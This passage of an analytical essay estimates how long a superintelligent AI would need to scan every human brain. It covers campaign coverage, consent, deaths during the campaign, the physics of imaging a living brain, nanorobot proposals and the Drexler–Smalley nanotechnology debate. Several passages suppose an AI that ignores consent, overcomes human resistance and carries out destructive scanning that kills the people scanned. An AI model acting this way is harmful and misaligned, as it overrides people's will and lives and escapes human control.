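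Responses to UK Biobank's invitations slowed in the same way on a small scale. About 12 per cent of people booked after the first email, 7 per cent after a reminder two weeks later and 4 per cent after another two weeks. If everyone had been equally easy to persuade, the first reminder would have brought in nearly as many people as the original email.

War makes some places inaccessible for years. India has had no wild polio since January 2011 (Andaman Sheekha, 2026), but the virus has persisted in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where fighting and local bans have kept vaccinators away from children. A τ measured in peaceful Indian districts can't be used to estimate τ in such places.

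Ships are a smaller problem. Roughly two million people work on merchant ships, and most reach a port within weeks, so an AI that could wait would lose little time. Crews spending the winter in Antarctica might have to wait months for a flight, and adding more scanners would not shorten the wait for a ship or a plane.

Isolated peoples live in small groups, mostly in the Amazon and New Guinea, and on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. They number perhaps in the thousands, so a project could scan 99 per cent of humanity without reaching them, but scanning everyone would require contact. They often have little immunity to common infections, so contact could kill people before they were scanned.

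An AI might not know when it had finished. The United Nations and U.S. Census Bureau estimates of the world's population differ by about 100 million people, more than the 83 million who would remain unscanned at 99 per cent coverage. Aadhaar had the same difficulty. Business Standard reported in 2016 that Aadhaar had enrolled 93 per cent of adults, but the figure depended on a population projection for the previous year. The AI could estimate how many people it had missed by checking a sample of places, as vaccination programmes do, but this would not find people who were missing from every place it checked.

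Human institutions have taken years to close gaps like this. India's full childhood immunisation coverage rose from 62 per cent in 2015 to 98.4 per cent in January 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. Because new children are born each year, the rise reflects improvement in the programme, not how long any one child waited. A superintelligence would presumably learn faster, but much of the delay comes from the people and places involved.

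### Consent and resistance

People who want to take part do much of the work of a campaign themselves. They find the site, arrive on time and tell their neighbours. If only a share w of people are willing, coverage becomes

coverage = w × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

and it levels off at w however long the campaign lasts. The value of w varies enormously between campaigns. UK Biobank wrote to 9.2 million people when it began, and 5.5 per cent joined. Of the members it later invited for imaging, 31 per cent were interested, 71 per cent of those were eligible and booked, and 97 per cent of those came, which makes 21 per cent overall. Some of the shortfall was medical, since people with certain metal implants can't safely have an MRI scan.

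Wuhan reached 92.9 per cent with everyone's consent, given by parents for children, but the test was free and the city had just come out of lockdown. Aadhaar enrolment was also voluntary, as the government told India's parliament in a reply held by the Parliament Digital Library, but people had a strong reason to enrol because the number was becoming the way to receive subsidies. In Israel, COVID-19 vaccination was already levelling off in June 2021, with just under 60 per cent of people fully vaccinated. Airfinity attributed the limit in such countries to demand.

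None of these campaigns asked people to give up their bodies. The few people who now choose cryopreservation do so at the end of their lives. An AI that required consent would probably get very few healthy volunteers for preservation, so it would have to wait until people were terminally ill, and they might still refuse. Scanning that left people alive and unharmed could have a much higher w, perhaps as high as a popular vaccine's if it took little time.

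An AI that ignored consent would not be limited by refusals, but it would lose people's cooperation. People would stop coming to fixed sites, so it would need more mobile units, and each unit would take longer per person. If a share r of people took k times as long as a willing person, the machine time would grow by a factor of 1 + r × (k − 1). If half of people took five times as long, the campaign would need three times as many stations, or the same stations for three times as long. Both inputs are invented, and no vaccination or testing campaign offers a basis for them.

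Resistance would also lengthen τ, probably by more as time went on, since people who learned what was happening would have reason to hide. The formula for the last people assumes that they don't react to the campaign, so once they do, it gives only a lower limit on the time. Records of peaceful campaigns don't show how far the true time would exceed that limit.

### Births and deaths during the campaign

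About 360,000 people are born each day, roughly twice as many as die. If births continued at that rate, which they might if scanning left people alive, coverage would never quite reach 100 per cent. With a τ of seven days, about 2.5 million newborns would always be waiting. Keeping up with births would take only 60,000 stations running without a break, at four hours per scan (arithmetic). A destructive campaign would kill the people it scanned, so births and deaths from other causes would both fall as it went on.

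If a one-year campaign reached people at a steady rate and in random order, the average wait would be six months. About 170,000 people die of ordinary causes each day, so about 31 million, or 0.4 per cent of everyone alive at the start, would die before their turn (170,000 × 365 ÷ 2). In a one-month campaign, about 2.6 million would die before their turn. Fixing their brains hours after death would usually be too late.

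The order in which people are scanned greatly affects how many die before their turn. People over 65 make up about a tenth of the world's population and more than half of its deaths. If they account for 55 per cent of deaths and the one-year campaign scanned them first, the number of people who die before being scanned would fall from 31 million to about 17 million (own calculation). Scanning the sickest first would lower it further, but more of them would need a mobile unit because they are harder to move.

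Each month of preparation would lose about 5 million people, twice as many as a month-long campaign, because everyone is waiting during preparation and only about half are, on average, during the campaign. An AI trying to lose as few people as possible would therefore start with whatever stations it had, provided the early ones preserved brains well enough, and add more as its factories produced them.

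## Scanning a living brain in place

No known method can read the connections of a living human brain from outside the skull, and each falls too far short for better engineering to make it work. The proposals that might work would put billions or trillions of microscopic devices inside the brain, and nobody has built such a device. These devices could send out a description of every synapse in about a day without overheating the brain, but gathering that description could be much harder.

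### Magnetic resonance imaging

An MRI scanner uses magnets and radio pulses to draw a faint radio signal from hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water. The strength of the signal from one voxel depends on how many nuclei it contains, so it is proportional to the voxel's volume. Averaging repeated measurements raises the signal-to-noise ratio only with the square root of the scanning time. Halving the side of a voxel cuts the signal to an eighth, so reaching the same signal-to-noise ratio takes 64 times as long.

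The best MRI scans of living human brains have voxels very roughly 100 micrometres (a tenth of a millimetre) across, each holding an estimated 140,000 synapses. Voxels fine enough to trace every fibre, at 10 nanometres across, would be 10,000 times narrower. Each would give a signal 10^12 times weaker, and because averaging time grows with the square of the signal loss, the scan would take 10^24 times longer. If the coarse scan took an hour, the fine one would take about 10^20 years.

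Stronger magnets can't shorten the scan enough. At one tesla, only about one nucleus in 100,000 contributes to the signal, because the rest cancel out. Making every nucleus contribute would strengthen the signal up to 100,000-fold and cut the scan time by a factor of up to 10^10, but the scan would still take 11 billion years (arithmetic).

Water also moves during the measurement, and freezing the brain to stop it would kill the person. In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) calculated that a water molecule diffuses about 37 micrometres in a tenth of a second and 12 micrometres in a hundredth, which blurs any finer detail. By the same formula, it diffuses 10 nanometres in about seven billionths of a second, which is far too little time to record a usable signal.

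### X-rays

X-rays can pass through a head and have short enough wavelengths to show synapses, but the radiation dose is a problem. Each feature must scatter enough X-rays to stand out from random noise, and smaller features scatter far fewer. Howells, Beetz and colleagues calculated in *An assessment of the resolution limitation due to radiation-damage in x-ray diffraction microscopy*, a preprint whose final version appeared in 2009, that the required dose rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution. Seeing details half as large therefore takes 16 times the dose. Most of their measurements, including a series on freeze-dried yeast cells, fitted this rule, but some departed from it, with a power as low as 3.1.

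Biological samples can absorb only a limited dose of radiation before the details disappear. This tolerable dose in grays (joules absorbed per kilogram) is roughly 100 million times the resolution in nanometres. It equals the dose required for imaging at a resolution of about 10 nanometres, where both are around a billion grays. This limit applies to frozen samples, which withstand radiation much better than warm ones.

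A dose of four or five grays to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it unless they get treatment. Imaging a brain at 10 nanometres would take about a billion grays, or 200 million times that dose. Radiotherapists give brain tumours about 60 grays, but they aim it at part of the head and spread it over weeks, and imaging would take about 17 million times as much. A billion grays would also deliver enough heat to boil away the brain's water several hundred times over (all three multiples are calculated).

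Howells and colleagues rely on a theorem that a three-dimensional image, built from views at many angles, needs the same total dose as a flat one of equal resolution and quality, because each view contributes to the same sum. A contrast agent, which makes the membranes scatter more X-rays, would help because the dose falls with the square of the contrast, but it would have to raise the contrast about 14,000-fold to bring the dose down to five grays. Without one, the fourth-power rule gives a resolution of nearly two micrometres at one gray, too coarse for most axons. Even that is optimistic for a living head, since the rule assumes a small sample that absorbs few of the X-rays.

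### Light and sound

Light is harmless in moderate amounts, but brain tissue scatters it. Marblestone and colleagues put the average distance between scattering events at 25 to 200 micrometres for visible and near-infrared light. The deepest parts of a human brain are about five centimetres below the surface, at least 250 times that distance. The chance of a photon travelling five centimetres without scattering is therefore at most about one in 10^109, so no light source could image those parts directly.

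Neuroscientists partly avoid the scattering problem with two-photon microscopes, which focus infrared pulses on one spot at a time. Only that spot glows, so the microscope can collect the returning light without knowing which path it took. The method works to a depth of a little over a millimetre. Other researchers measure how tissue scatters light and shape the beam to cancel the effect, but blood flow and small movements keep changing the scattering, so the correction must be extremely fast. Even a perfect correction would leave ordinary optical blurring of about 200 nanometres at best, unless the operators added the special dyes and intense light used in super-resolution microscopes.

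Ultrasound travels deeper but has long wavelengths. At 100 megahertz it can resolve details about 15 micrometres across, and each centimetre of tissue weakens it 100,000-fold. Sound with a wavelength of 10 nanometres would have a frequency of 150 gigahertz. If absorption kept rising in proportion to frequency, that sound would lose more than four-fifths of its power in one micrometre of tissue.

The heartbeat makes all of these methods harder, because each pulse shifts parts of the brain by about a tenth of a millimetre, 10,000 times the width of a 10-nanometre voxel. A scanner outside the head would have to track every region to within a few nanometres for the whole scan.

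### Structure and activity

Much of the research on living brains concerns activity, meaning which neurons fire and when. A connectome records structure, and the two jobs have almost opposite requirements:

| | Recording activity | Reading structure |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest thing to tell apart | One neuron, roughly 20 micrometres | One thin fibre, 10 to 20 nanometres |
| Time allowed | About a millisecond per reading | Days, if the brain changes little |
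| Data for a human brain | About 86 trillion bits a second | About 1.7 × 10^16 bits in total |

The activity figure applies Marblestone and colleagues' minimum for a mouse, one bit per neuron per millisecond, to the human brain's 86 billion neurons. At that rate, about 200 seconds of activity produces as much data as the whole synapse list contains (our calculation). A method that records activity well can still be useless for mapping a connectome. For example, an electrode that picks up the firing of 100 nearby neurons can't show how they are wired.

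Marblestone and colleagues asked whether anyone could record every neuron in a mouse brain, and found that every existing approach needed improvements of several powers of ten. They don't estimate how long it would take to map a connectome, but the limits they describe on heat, communication and displaced tissue apply to any device inside a brain. They call their calculations first approximations, and their chip performance figures date from 2013.

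### Proposals for devices inside the brain

A device beside a synapse would avoid most of the problems of scanning from outside the head. It would not need to image through centimetres of tissue, and it would move with the tissue at each heartbeat. Several writers have proposed such devices, though some works cited for the idea describe something else.

In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote that he thought light and electron microscopes, combined with automatic image analysis, could map the cellular connections of a whole human brain within a few decades. His 1994 article on molecular repair of the brain describes roughly 3 × 10^15 tiny machines working for about three years, but they would take apart and rebuild a frozen brain rather than scan a living one.

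*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also concentrates on preserved brains. It lists three obstacles to scanning a living one: the tissue moves, the signal has to cross the whole brain, and the scan must not deposit harmful energy. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that MRI was the only known method that could overcome all three even in principle, and that the movement of water would keep it from resolving details nearly as small as synapses. The molecular machines they discuss would take apart a preserved brain.

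The idea of scanning a living brain with devices inside it comes mainly from Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who set out designs for medical nanorobots in his book *Nanomedicine* (1999). Freitas proposed that these robots could monitor signals in living neurons, feel surfaces with a fine probe and send data out through a network of very thin optical fibres.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, popularised a simpler version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Billions of devices about the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries, scan the neurons they passed and transmit the data wirelessly. They wouldn't have to enter the tissue, but neighbouring capillaries are about 40 micrometres apart, so a device would have to resolve 10-nanometre details up to 20 micrometres away. Kurzweil doesn't explain which kind of sensor could do this.

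The most detailed plan is by Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019), in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, with Freitas as a co-author. Its main purpose is to connect people's brains to computers, but the devices would also map the connectome and update the map regularly. There would be three kinds:

| Device | Number | Volume of each | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptobot | About 240 trillion | 0.5 cubic micrometres | One beside each synapse |
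| Endoneurobot | About 86 billion | 10 cubic micrometres | At the start of each neuron's axon |
| Gliabot | About 85 billion | 10 cubic micrometres | Inside the brain's supporting cells |

Clinicians would inject the devices into the patient's bloodstream, and the devices would then cross the blood–brain barrier, the tightly sealed layer of cells that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. Martins and colleagues suggest copying white blood cells, which squeeze between the cells of vessel walls. About a trillion transport devices would each make ten trips, carrying 24 synaptobots at a time, to deliver them all. At least 90 per cent of today's injected nanoparticles end up in other organs.

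The synaptobots would crawl from a neuron's body along its branches at up to one micrometre a second, about as fast as the cell's own components travel. An axon linking the two halves of the brain can be ten centimetres long, so reaching its far end at that speed would take 28 hours. A device on the receiving neuron could reach the same synapse much sooner, because dendrites are far shorter, but some device would still have to follow the axon back to find which neuron it came from.

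The devices would sense electrical signals with tiny transistors and measure structure by touch. According to Martins and colleagues, a probe could map a patch of membrane 1.4 micrometres square in about two seconds, with one reading per square nanometre. If each cubic micrometre of brain contains about ten square micrometres of membrane, each synaptobot would cover 50 square micrometres, and touching every membrane would take less than a minute (own calculation). If the devices could get enough power, the scan would therefore take much less time than moving them into place.

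Martins and colleagues would send the synaptobots' data through the larger devices to a fibre network, and from there to transmitters on or inside the skull. The network would fill 30 cubic centimetres and carry up to 10^18 bits a second. The researchers want to follow the signals at every synapse as they happen, which would take about 6 × 10^16 bits a second, based on a calculation Martins and others published in 2012. One second of this data would contain more than three times as many bits as the complete synapse list.

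In their plan, the synaptobots alone would fill 121 cubic centimetres. Adding the fibres and the other two types of robot would bring the total to about 153, or 13 per cent of the brain's volume (arithmetic). Marblestone and colleagues assume that a recording method should displace no more than 1 per cent to avoid damage. They call that a first guess, but implants in the experiments they cite took up much less, under 0.1 per cent of the brain in rats and under 0.01 per cent in macaque monkeys.

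A scan that only read structure could use fewer devices and move them around. One per cent of a human brain is 12 cubic centimetres, enough for 24 trillion synaptobots. Each would cover about ten synapses and touch 500 square micrometres of membrane, which would take eight or nine minutes at the proposed speed. Using 24 trillion devices instead of 240 trillion would bring the plan within the guessed limit for displaced tissue and add little time, apart from the extra travel. All of these proposals assume that someone can build robots smaller than a bacterium, which scientists dispute.

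### Getting the data out

The memo that divided emulation into scanning and functionalization casts doubt on whether any of this could work. It argues that extracting petabytes from a living brain would need an extraordinary data rate that no known channel could carry without damaging the tissue. The memo gives no calculation, but the claim can be tested using its estimate that a list of all the synapses comes to 1.7 × 10^16 bits, about two petabytes.

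The data rate depends on the time allowed, and so does the energy available for each bit. If the devices may release P watts of heat for T seconds while sending N bits, then

energy per bit = P × T ÷ N

Marblestone and colleagues estimate that a half-gram mouse brain could absorb about 40 milliwatts before warming by 2 °C, a rise that brain tissue can tolerate for hours without severe damage. Blood carries most of the heat away, so the limit grows roughly with the brain's mass and would be about 100 watts for a human brain, which produces about 15 watts of its own heat. A power budget of 10 watts is therefore cautious, since by the same formula it would warm the brain by about 0.2 °C.

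| Read-out time | Data rate | Energy per bit at 10 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 280 terabits a second | 0.035 picojoules |
| 1 hour | 4.7 terabits a second | 2 picojoules |
| 1 day | 200 gigabits a second | 50 picojoules |
| 1 week | 28 gigabits a second | 360 picojoules |
| 30 days | 6.6 gigabits a second | 1,500 picojoules |

The radio tags that track goods in shops and warehouses use about 78 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, according to Marblestone and colleagues. At that efficiency, chips using 10 watts could send the whole list in about 37 hours (arithmetic). One optical fibre can carry several terabits a second, many times the rate needed for a day-long read-out. The memo's objection therefore applies to a read-out lasting seconds but not to one lasting days.

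Recording a brain's activity is much more demanding than scanning its structure. Marblestone and colleagues want to get 100 gigabits a second out of a mouse brain within its 40-milliwatt power limit, which leaves 0.4 picojoules per bit. A day-long structural scan of a human brain would have 125 times as much energy available for each bit. So their conclusion that chips need to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient doesn't apply to a slow connectome scan.

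Radio would still fail to send all the data. Radio waves long enough to pass easily through the brain carry too little data, and those short enough to carry it fade quickly in tissue. Adding transmitters doesn't solve this, because they interfere with each other unless they are about a wavelength apart. Microwaves at 10 gigahertz have a wavelength of three centimetres, so only a few dozen transmitters would fit in a human brain. Infrared light, ultrasound and fibres are better options.

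Infrared light scatters, which can help communication because signals from different transmitters take different random paths, and receivers can use those differences to separate them. The light would fade before crossing a whole human brain, so devices would have to relay messages, using energy at each hop. A signal that made 100 hops at 50 picojoules each would need 100 times the energy budget for a day.

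Ultrasound at 10 megahertz loses about 99.7 per cent of its power over five centimetres of brain, but a good receiver could still detect the rest. Half a centimetre of skull would weaken it by a further calculated factor of 100 billion, so the receivers would have to sit inside the skull. Fibres avoid both losses but take up space.

The devices also need power, and delivering it can produce much of the heat. In one implant that Marblestone and colleagues describe, a transmitter sent out 50 milliwatts to run a chip that used a hundredth of a milliwatt. If tissue absorbed most of the rest, the heat could be nearly 5,000 times what the chip alone produced. Devices that ran on blood sugar would avoid this loss, but the fuel cells of 2013 supplied only a ten-thousandth to a millionth of the power a small radio chip needed.

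The devices could also avoid most of the transmission by storing what they found and delivering it after leaving the brain. At the density of 2013 memory cards, the synapse list would need about five square metres of chip. If the chips were 10 micrometres thick, they would fill 50 cubic centimetres, or 4 per cent of the brain's volume, so the devices would need denser chips, or DNA if they could write it quickly enough.

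### Sensing and processing

The data-rate calculation covers the extracted data, which exist only after something has examined the tissue and mapped its connections. At the resolution that Collins and colleagues accept, a human brain contains about 2 × 10^20 voxels. Ten watts for a day is 864,000 joules, or about four femtojoules per voxel (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule).

Marblestone and colleagues estimate that today's chips use about one femtojoule each time they switch a bit. At that rate the budget would allow four switching events per voxel, and software needs many more to determine whether a voxel belongs to one fibre or its neighbour. With 1,000 events per voxel, the processing would release 200 million joules and take nearly eight months at 10 watts, or 23 days at 100 watts. Sending out the raw images instead would not help much. At one byte per voxel, they would total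 1.6 × 10^21 bits, almost 100,000 times the synapse list, and the budget for a day-long read-out would allow only half a femtojoule per bit (all arithmetic).

Sensing the tissue with light would take a lot of energy, even for devices right beside it. A two-photon microscope uses pulses of about 0.1 nanojoules. One pulse per voxel would use over 20,000 times the energy budget for a day, and at 10 watts the scan would take more than 60 years. Touch probes might use far less energy, but nobody has demonstrated one working inside a living cell at close to the proposed speed.

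Chips could in principle use far less energy than they do now. Erasing one bit at body temperature must release at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, the Landauer limit. Marblestone and colleagues consider tens of times that amount ambitious but realistic for future electronics. At that efficiency, a scan using 1,000 events per voxel would take about an hour at 10 watts instead of eight months. The heat limit therefore doesn't rule out a scan within days, but it would require electronics hundreds of times more efficient than those of 2013, or a method that examines far fewer points.

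The same limit rules out running the devices that Martins and colleagues propose at full speed. They suggest that each synaptobot carry a computer capable of 100 million operations a second. Together, 240 trillion synaptobots would perform 2.4 × 10^22 operations a second. Even if each operation erased only one bit and used the least energy physically possible, the computers would release more than 70 watts of heat. At the efficiency that Marblestone and colleagues call realistic, they would release about 4,000 watts and cook the brain (arithmetic). Designs that avoid erasing bits might escape the limit, but the computers would more likely have to sit idle most of the time.

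A 10-watt limit, shared evenly, would give each synaptobot about 40 femtowatts. With today's chips, that is enough for about 40 switching events a second, but the touch probe is supposed to make a million readings a second. A day-long scan could spread the readings out, but the minute-long scan calculated from the probe's speed would have to use almost as little energy per reading as physics allows.

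Running the scans would also take far less energy if brains were scanned in place. Ten watts for a day is 0.24 kilowatt-hours, compared with the 70 million kilowatt-hours that the working design of light-sheet microscope would use on one brain. Scanning all 8.3 billion people would release about two billion kilowatt-hours inside their brains, which the world's power stations now generate in about half an hour (arithmetic). Even if powering the devices from outside took 5,000 times as much energy, the total would be about a third of the electricity the world generates in a year. Making the devices would add an unknown amount.

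### What a living brain adds

A living brain changes during a scan. When a synapse strengthens during learning, the small bump on the dendrite that receives the signal can grow by 50 to 200 per cent and stay larger for over an hour, according to experiments that Martins and colleagues review. Some proteins at the synapse change within seconds, while new connections form and old ones disappear over days and weeks. A day-long scan would therefore record different parts of the brain at different times, and might capture one synapse before the person learned something and a related synapse afterwards.

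It is unclear how much changes in the brain during a scan would matter. People remain themselves through a day of such changes, which suggests that small timing errors would lose little. But the scan would combine measurements from different times into a state the brain was never in, and a model built from it might behave oddly if the strengths of connected synapses had to match. The devices could limit the problem by scanning connected regions together, recording the time of each measurement and rescanning anything that had changed. Scanning during sleep would avoid new experiences, though synapses change then too.

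Repeating the scan would also reveal mistakes. Devices that stayed in the brain could rescan a fibre that the software had lost, which is impossible once destructive scanning has used up the tissue. If 1 per cent of synapses changed each day, a daily update would add only about 1.7 × 10^14 bits, or an average of two gigabits a second (arithmetic). The same devices could record activity and structure together, providing evidence that researchers lack for working out how neurons behave. Researchers could also compare a test emulation's responses with those of the living person.

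No one has tested whether the person would come through unharmed. Martins and colleagues cite experiments in which flexible electronic mesh stayed in brain tissue for at least a year without signs of lasting inflammation. Those meshes were small and stayed where the researchers put them. Trillions of devices passing through the brain's vessels could block them and cause strokes, because the vessels narrow to three or four micrometres and the proposed transport devices are about three micrometres long. A trillion transport devices would take up 20 cubic centimetres, about a tenth of the volume of blood in the brain. If an AI scanned everyone before discovering a fault that harmed one person in a thousand, the fault would harm eight million people.

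For an AI that wanted people to survive, a safe in-place scan would avoid the main drawback of preservation, but it would protect nobody until it was finished. If everyone's scan started at once and took a week, about 1.2 million people would die of ordinary causes before theirs was complete, although the AI might keep the partial data. A finished scan would also go out of date, so someone who died ten years later would lose the memories of those years unless the devices had kept updating it.

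## Whether the required nanotechnology can be built, and how fast

Nobody has built the kind of machine that in-place scanning would need, and scientists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether anyone could. If such machines are possible and can copy themselves, producing enough for everyone alive would take between a day and a few months. The time needed to get the first one working is less certain, and estimates for a superintelligence run from weeks to decades. At least one Nobel laureate thought the best-known design could never work.

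### Drexler's case

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at MIT, started the debate with *Molecular Engineering* (1981). He proposed that people learn to design proteins, build molecular machinery from them, and use it to position reactive molecules with atomic precision. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) called such a device an *assembler*, and *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed the physics in detail, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. Drexler co-founded the institute to prepare people for the technology.

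In ordinary chemistry, molecules tumble in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide in the right way. Drexler's machine would hold a reactive molecule on a stiff tip and press it against the spot where it should bond, a process called *mechanosynthesis*. The machine would keep molecules away from places where they might react wrongly. It would also line them up for each collision, which should make the reactions fast.

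The machine's small size also makes it fast. A factory robot whose hand moves one centimetre per job, at one centimetre a second, does one job a second. A molecular arm whose tip moves at the same speed over ten nanometres does a million jobs a second. Drexler calculated this rate for an arm of four million atoms, not counting its base and controls, and estimated that a complete molecular factory could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), a paper on the dangers of runaway self-copying machines, includes both figures. Drexler also expected each step to be as reliable as a switching operation in a computer.

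Heat works against that reliability, because it keeps every part of a small machine jiggling. If the tip is held with stiffness s at absolute temperature T, the chance that it is more than a distance d to the side of its target at any moment is

P = e^(−s × d² ÷ (2 × k × T))

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Take a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, body temperature, and a distance of 0.15 nanometres, about the length of a carbon–carbon bond. The chance is then about four in a trillion. With half the stiffness, it is two in a million. Freitas estimates that the simplest assembler would contain about 70 million atoms. If each needed one placement, the stiffer arm would misplace an atom in fewer than one copy in 3,000, while the softer arm would misplace about 140 atoms in every copy (arithmetic). This is why Drexler's designs use diamond and similarly stiff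 materials.

Drexler's most persuasive argument is based on living cells, which contain motors, pumps and ribosomes. The ribosomes build proteins one unit at a time from genetic instructions. Evolution produced these machines from soft materials by trial and error, so Drexler argued that engineers with better materials and deliberate designs should be able to do more.

### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. In a 2001 article, he argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit into the space. He argued that they would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

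*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the letters in which the two debated the idea. Drexler replied that he had never proposed assemblers with fingers. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes position molecules without them, and that the atoms within a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours while it reacts. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work only in water, where nobody can make steel, silicon or most other materials modern technology depends on.

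Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would do what water does in a cell. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the desired one, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

The finger argument failed against the machines Drexler had actually described. The claim about water was also too strong, since industry already grows diamond from hot gas. In June 2004 Drexler said he knew of no scientist willing to endorse it, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. The New Atlantis (2004) went further, saying that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. But answering Smalley's last question, how many reactions would work, required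 experiments, and neither man had any.

### Jones on heat, friction and water

The physicist Richard Jones took Drexler's calculations more seriously. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he wrote that *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors and breaks no physical laws, but leaves many vital parts as "black boxes". In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he also used the example of living cells to argue against Drexler's designs. Evolution has spent billions of years adapting cells to constant jostling and sticky surfaces. Proteins work by changing shape and sticking to one another, so their softness is an advantage in these conditions, which scaled-down gears and pistons would have to overcome.

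Jones listed the obstacles in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. The surfaces of small pieces of diamond may rearrange into something like graphite, so a gear might not keep its designed shape. The supports that hold an arm would wobble as much as the arm. Drexler's estimates of friction were much too low where researchers could compare them with detailed simulations, and heat from friction would make the surfaces less stable. Drexler had designed a motor only in outline and had not worked out a valve that could let in raw materials while keeping out every stray molecule of water and oxygen. Nobody had explained how to get from soft protein tools to hard diamond ones.

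One reader replied that a graphite coating might help, and another that existing filters might solve the purity problem. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group led by Freitas and Merkle, added Jones's points to its own list of unsolved problems, which it said was almost certainly incomplete.

These objections matter more for brain scanning than for manufacturing. A factory could run cold and in a vacuum, and Jones did not rule out that Drexler's machines might work at three degrees above absolute zero. A scanning device would have to work for days at 37 °C in salty, protein-rich fluid, with its moving parts sealed off and its sensors exposed. A working factory would therefore not prove that the devices it made could read a living brain.

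### Two reviews of the evidence

*A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council review ordered by the US Congress, found Drexler's proposals hard to judge because many of the key steps had not been demonstrated. It concluded that the attainable speed, error rate, energy efficiency and range of reactions "cannot be reliably predicted". It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. A rocket put the first satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't show whether Drexler's proposals will work.

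The committee wanted experiments that would test the theory step by step, but few followed. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist writing as titotal, traces what happened. The Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to finish three of its four stages by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. All its listed publications were theoretical or computational, and the only experimental team to join was led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham.

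Moriarty's team gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the relevant surface atom by atom, and without such images nobody can tell whether a placement has worked. The team switched to silicon, where it used a tip to flip an atomic-scale mechanical switch, but it never deposited carbon on diamond.

titotal also describes a simulated tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Lowering the tool was easy, but the atoms tended to come away again when it was withdrawn. The better of two versions failed four times out of five. Another simulation later found that it worked every time, which titotal doubts. The simulated tools could also react with one another, which would ruin them.

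titotal guesses that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the current pace, if it ever comes. The experimental record is weak evidence about whether it is possible, because one team working for ten months is a tiny effort. It is better evidence that theory misses practical obstacles, since years of calculations about diamond tools had not revealed that experimenters could barely see the surface.

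### What laboratories can make now

Researchers have moved single atoms with scanning-probe microscopes since 1990, when a team at IBM spelled the company's name in xenon atoms. In 2004 an Australian group placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon by removing selected hydrogen atoms from its surface and letting a chemical react in the gaps. Researchers building on this method had made small quantum processors by 2025. The method is a form of atomically precise manufacturing, but it is slow and makes thin patterns inside a crystal, not free-moving machines.

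Researchers have built more machine-like devices from DNA. They can design strands that fold themselves into boxes, tubes and other shapes, and one team used a DNA device to attack tumours in mice. In 2018 a group in Munich built an arm about 25 nanometres long that swings when an electric field changes. A group at New York University reported in 2023 that DNA devices could assemble copies of themselves, though the researchers had to supply ready-made pieces and drive each cycle with changes in temperature and light.

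Protein design has advanced fastest. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins with computers. In 2023 his group reported that about one in five of its computer-designed proteins bound to their intended targets, compared with well under one in a hundred for earlier methods. In 2025 it described new enzymes that carried out a reaction with several steps. Proteins that move, sense and respond are still much harder to design than proteins that only bind to a target.

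As far as is publicly known, no laboratory has used mechanosynthesis to make a diamond-like machine with moving parts, and no artificial molecular machine copies itself from simple raw materials without help.

### Dry machines and engineered biology

*Dry* machines would be stiff structures like Drexler's, with working parts sealed in a vacuum. *Engineered biology* means designed proteins, DNA devices and modified cells that work in water. Jones thought the quickest route to sophisticated molecular machines was to strip down existing cells and reuse their parts. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow on its own in the laboratory. It divides about every three hours.

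Most of the scanning proposals need dry machines. Martins and colleagues' synaptobots would rely on transistors and fast touch probes, and the long-range sensors that Kurzweil's devices would need have no obvious equivalent in biology.

Modified cells could do parts of the job. White blood cells can already cross vessel walls, and doctors alter patients' white blood cells to treat some cancers. Cells could also store their results in DNA.

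Another approach could map the connections by genetic sequencing, without any pictures. In 2012 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed giving every neuron its own random genetic label and joining the labels of any two neurons that meet at a synapse. A laboratory could then sequence the joined pairs to get a list of connections. If the labels were 30 letters long, only about 6,000 of a brain's 86 billion neurons would share one by chance, and all the joined pairs would weigh about ten micrograms as DNA (arithmetic).

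Researchers have used such labels to trace where axons go in mice, but they had to remove the brain to read them. In a living person, cells would have to carry the pairs out, and nobody has shown how they could do this. The method would also need to add genes to nearly every neuron. It would miss the shapes and sizes of synapses unless further molecules recorded them, so even a complete connectome might not be a full scan.

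### Why self-copying matters

One gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. A single arm that placed a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to build a gram. Making useful amounts therefore takes enormous numbers of arms, and the only quick way to get them is for arms to build more arms.

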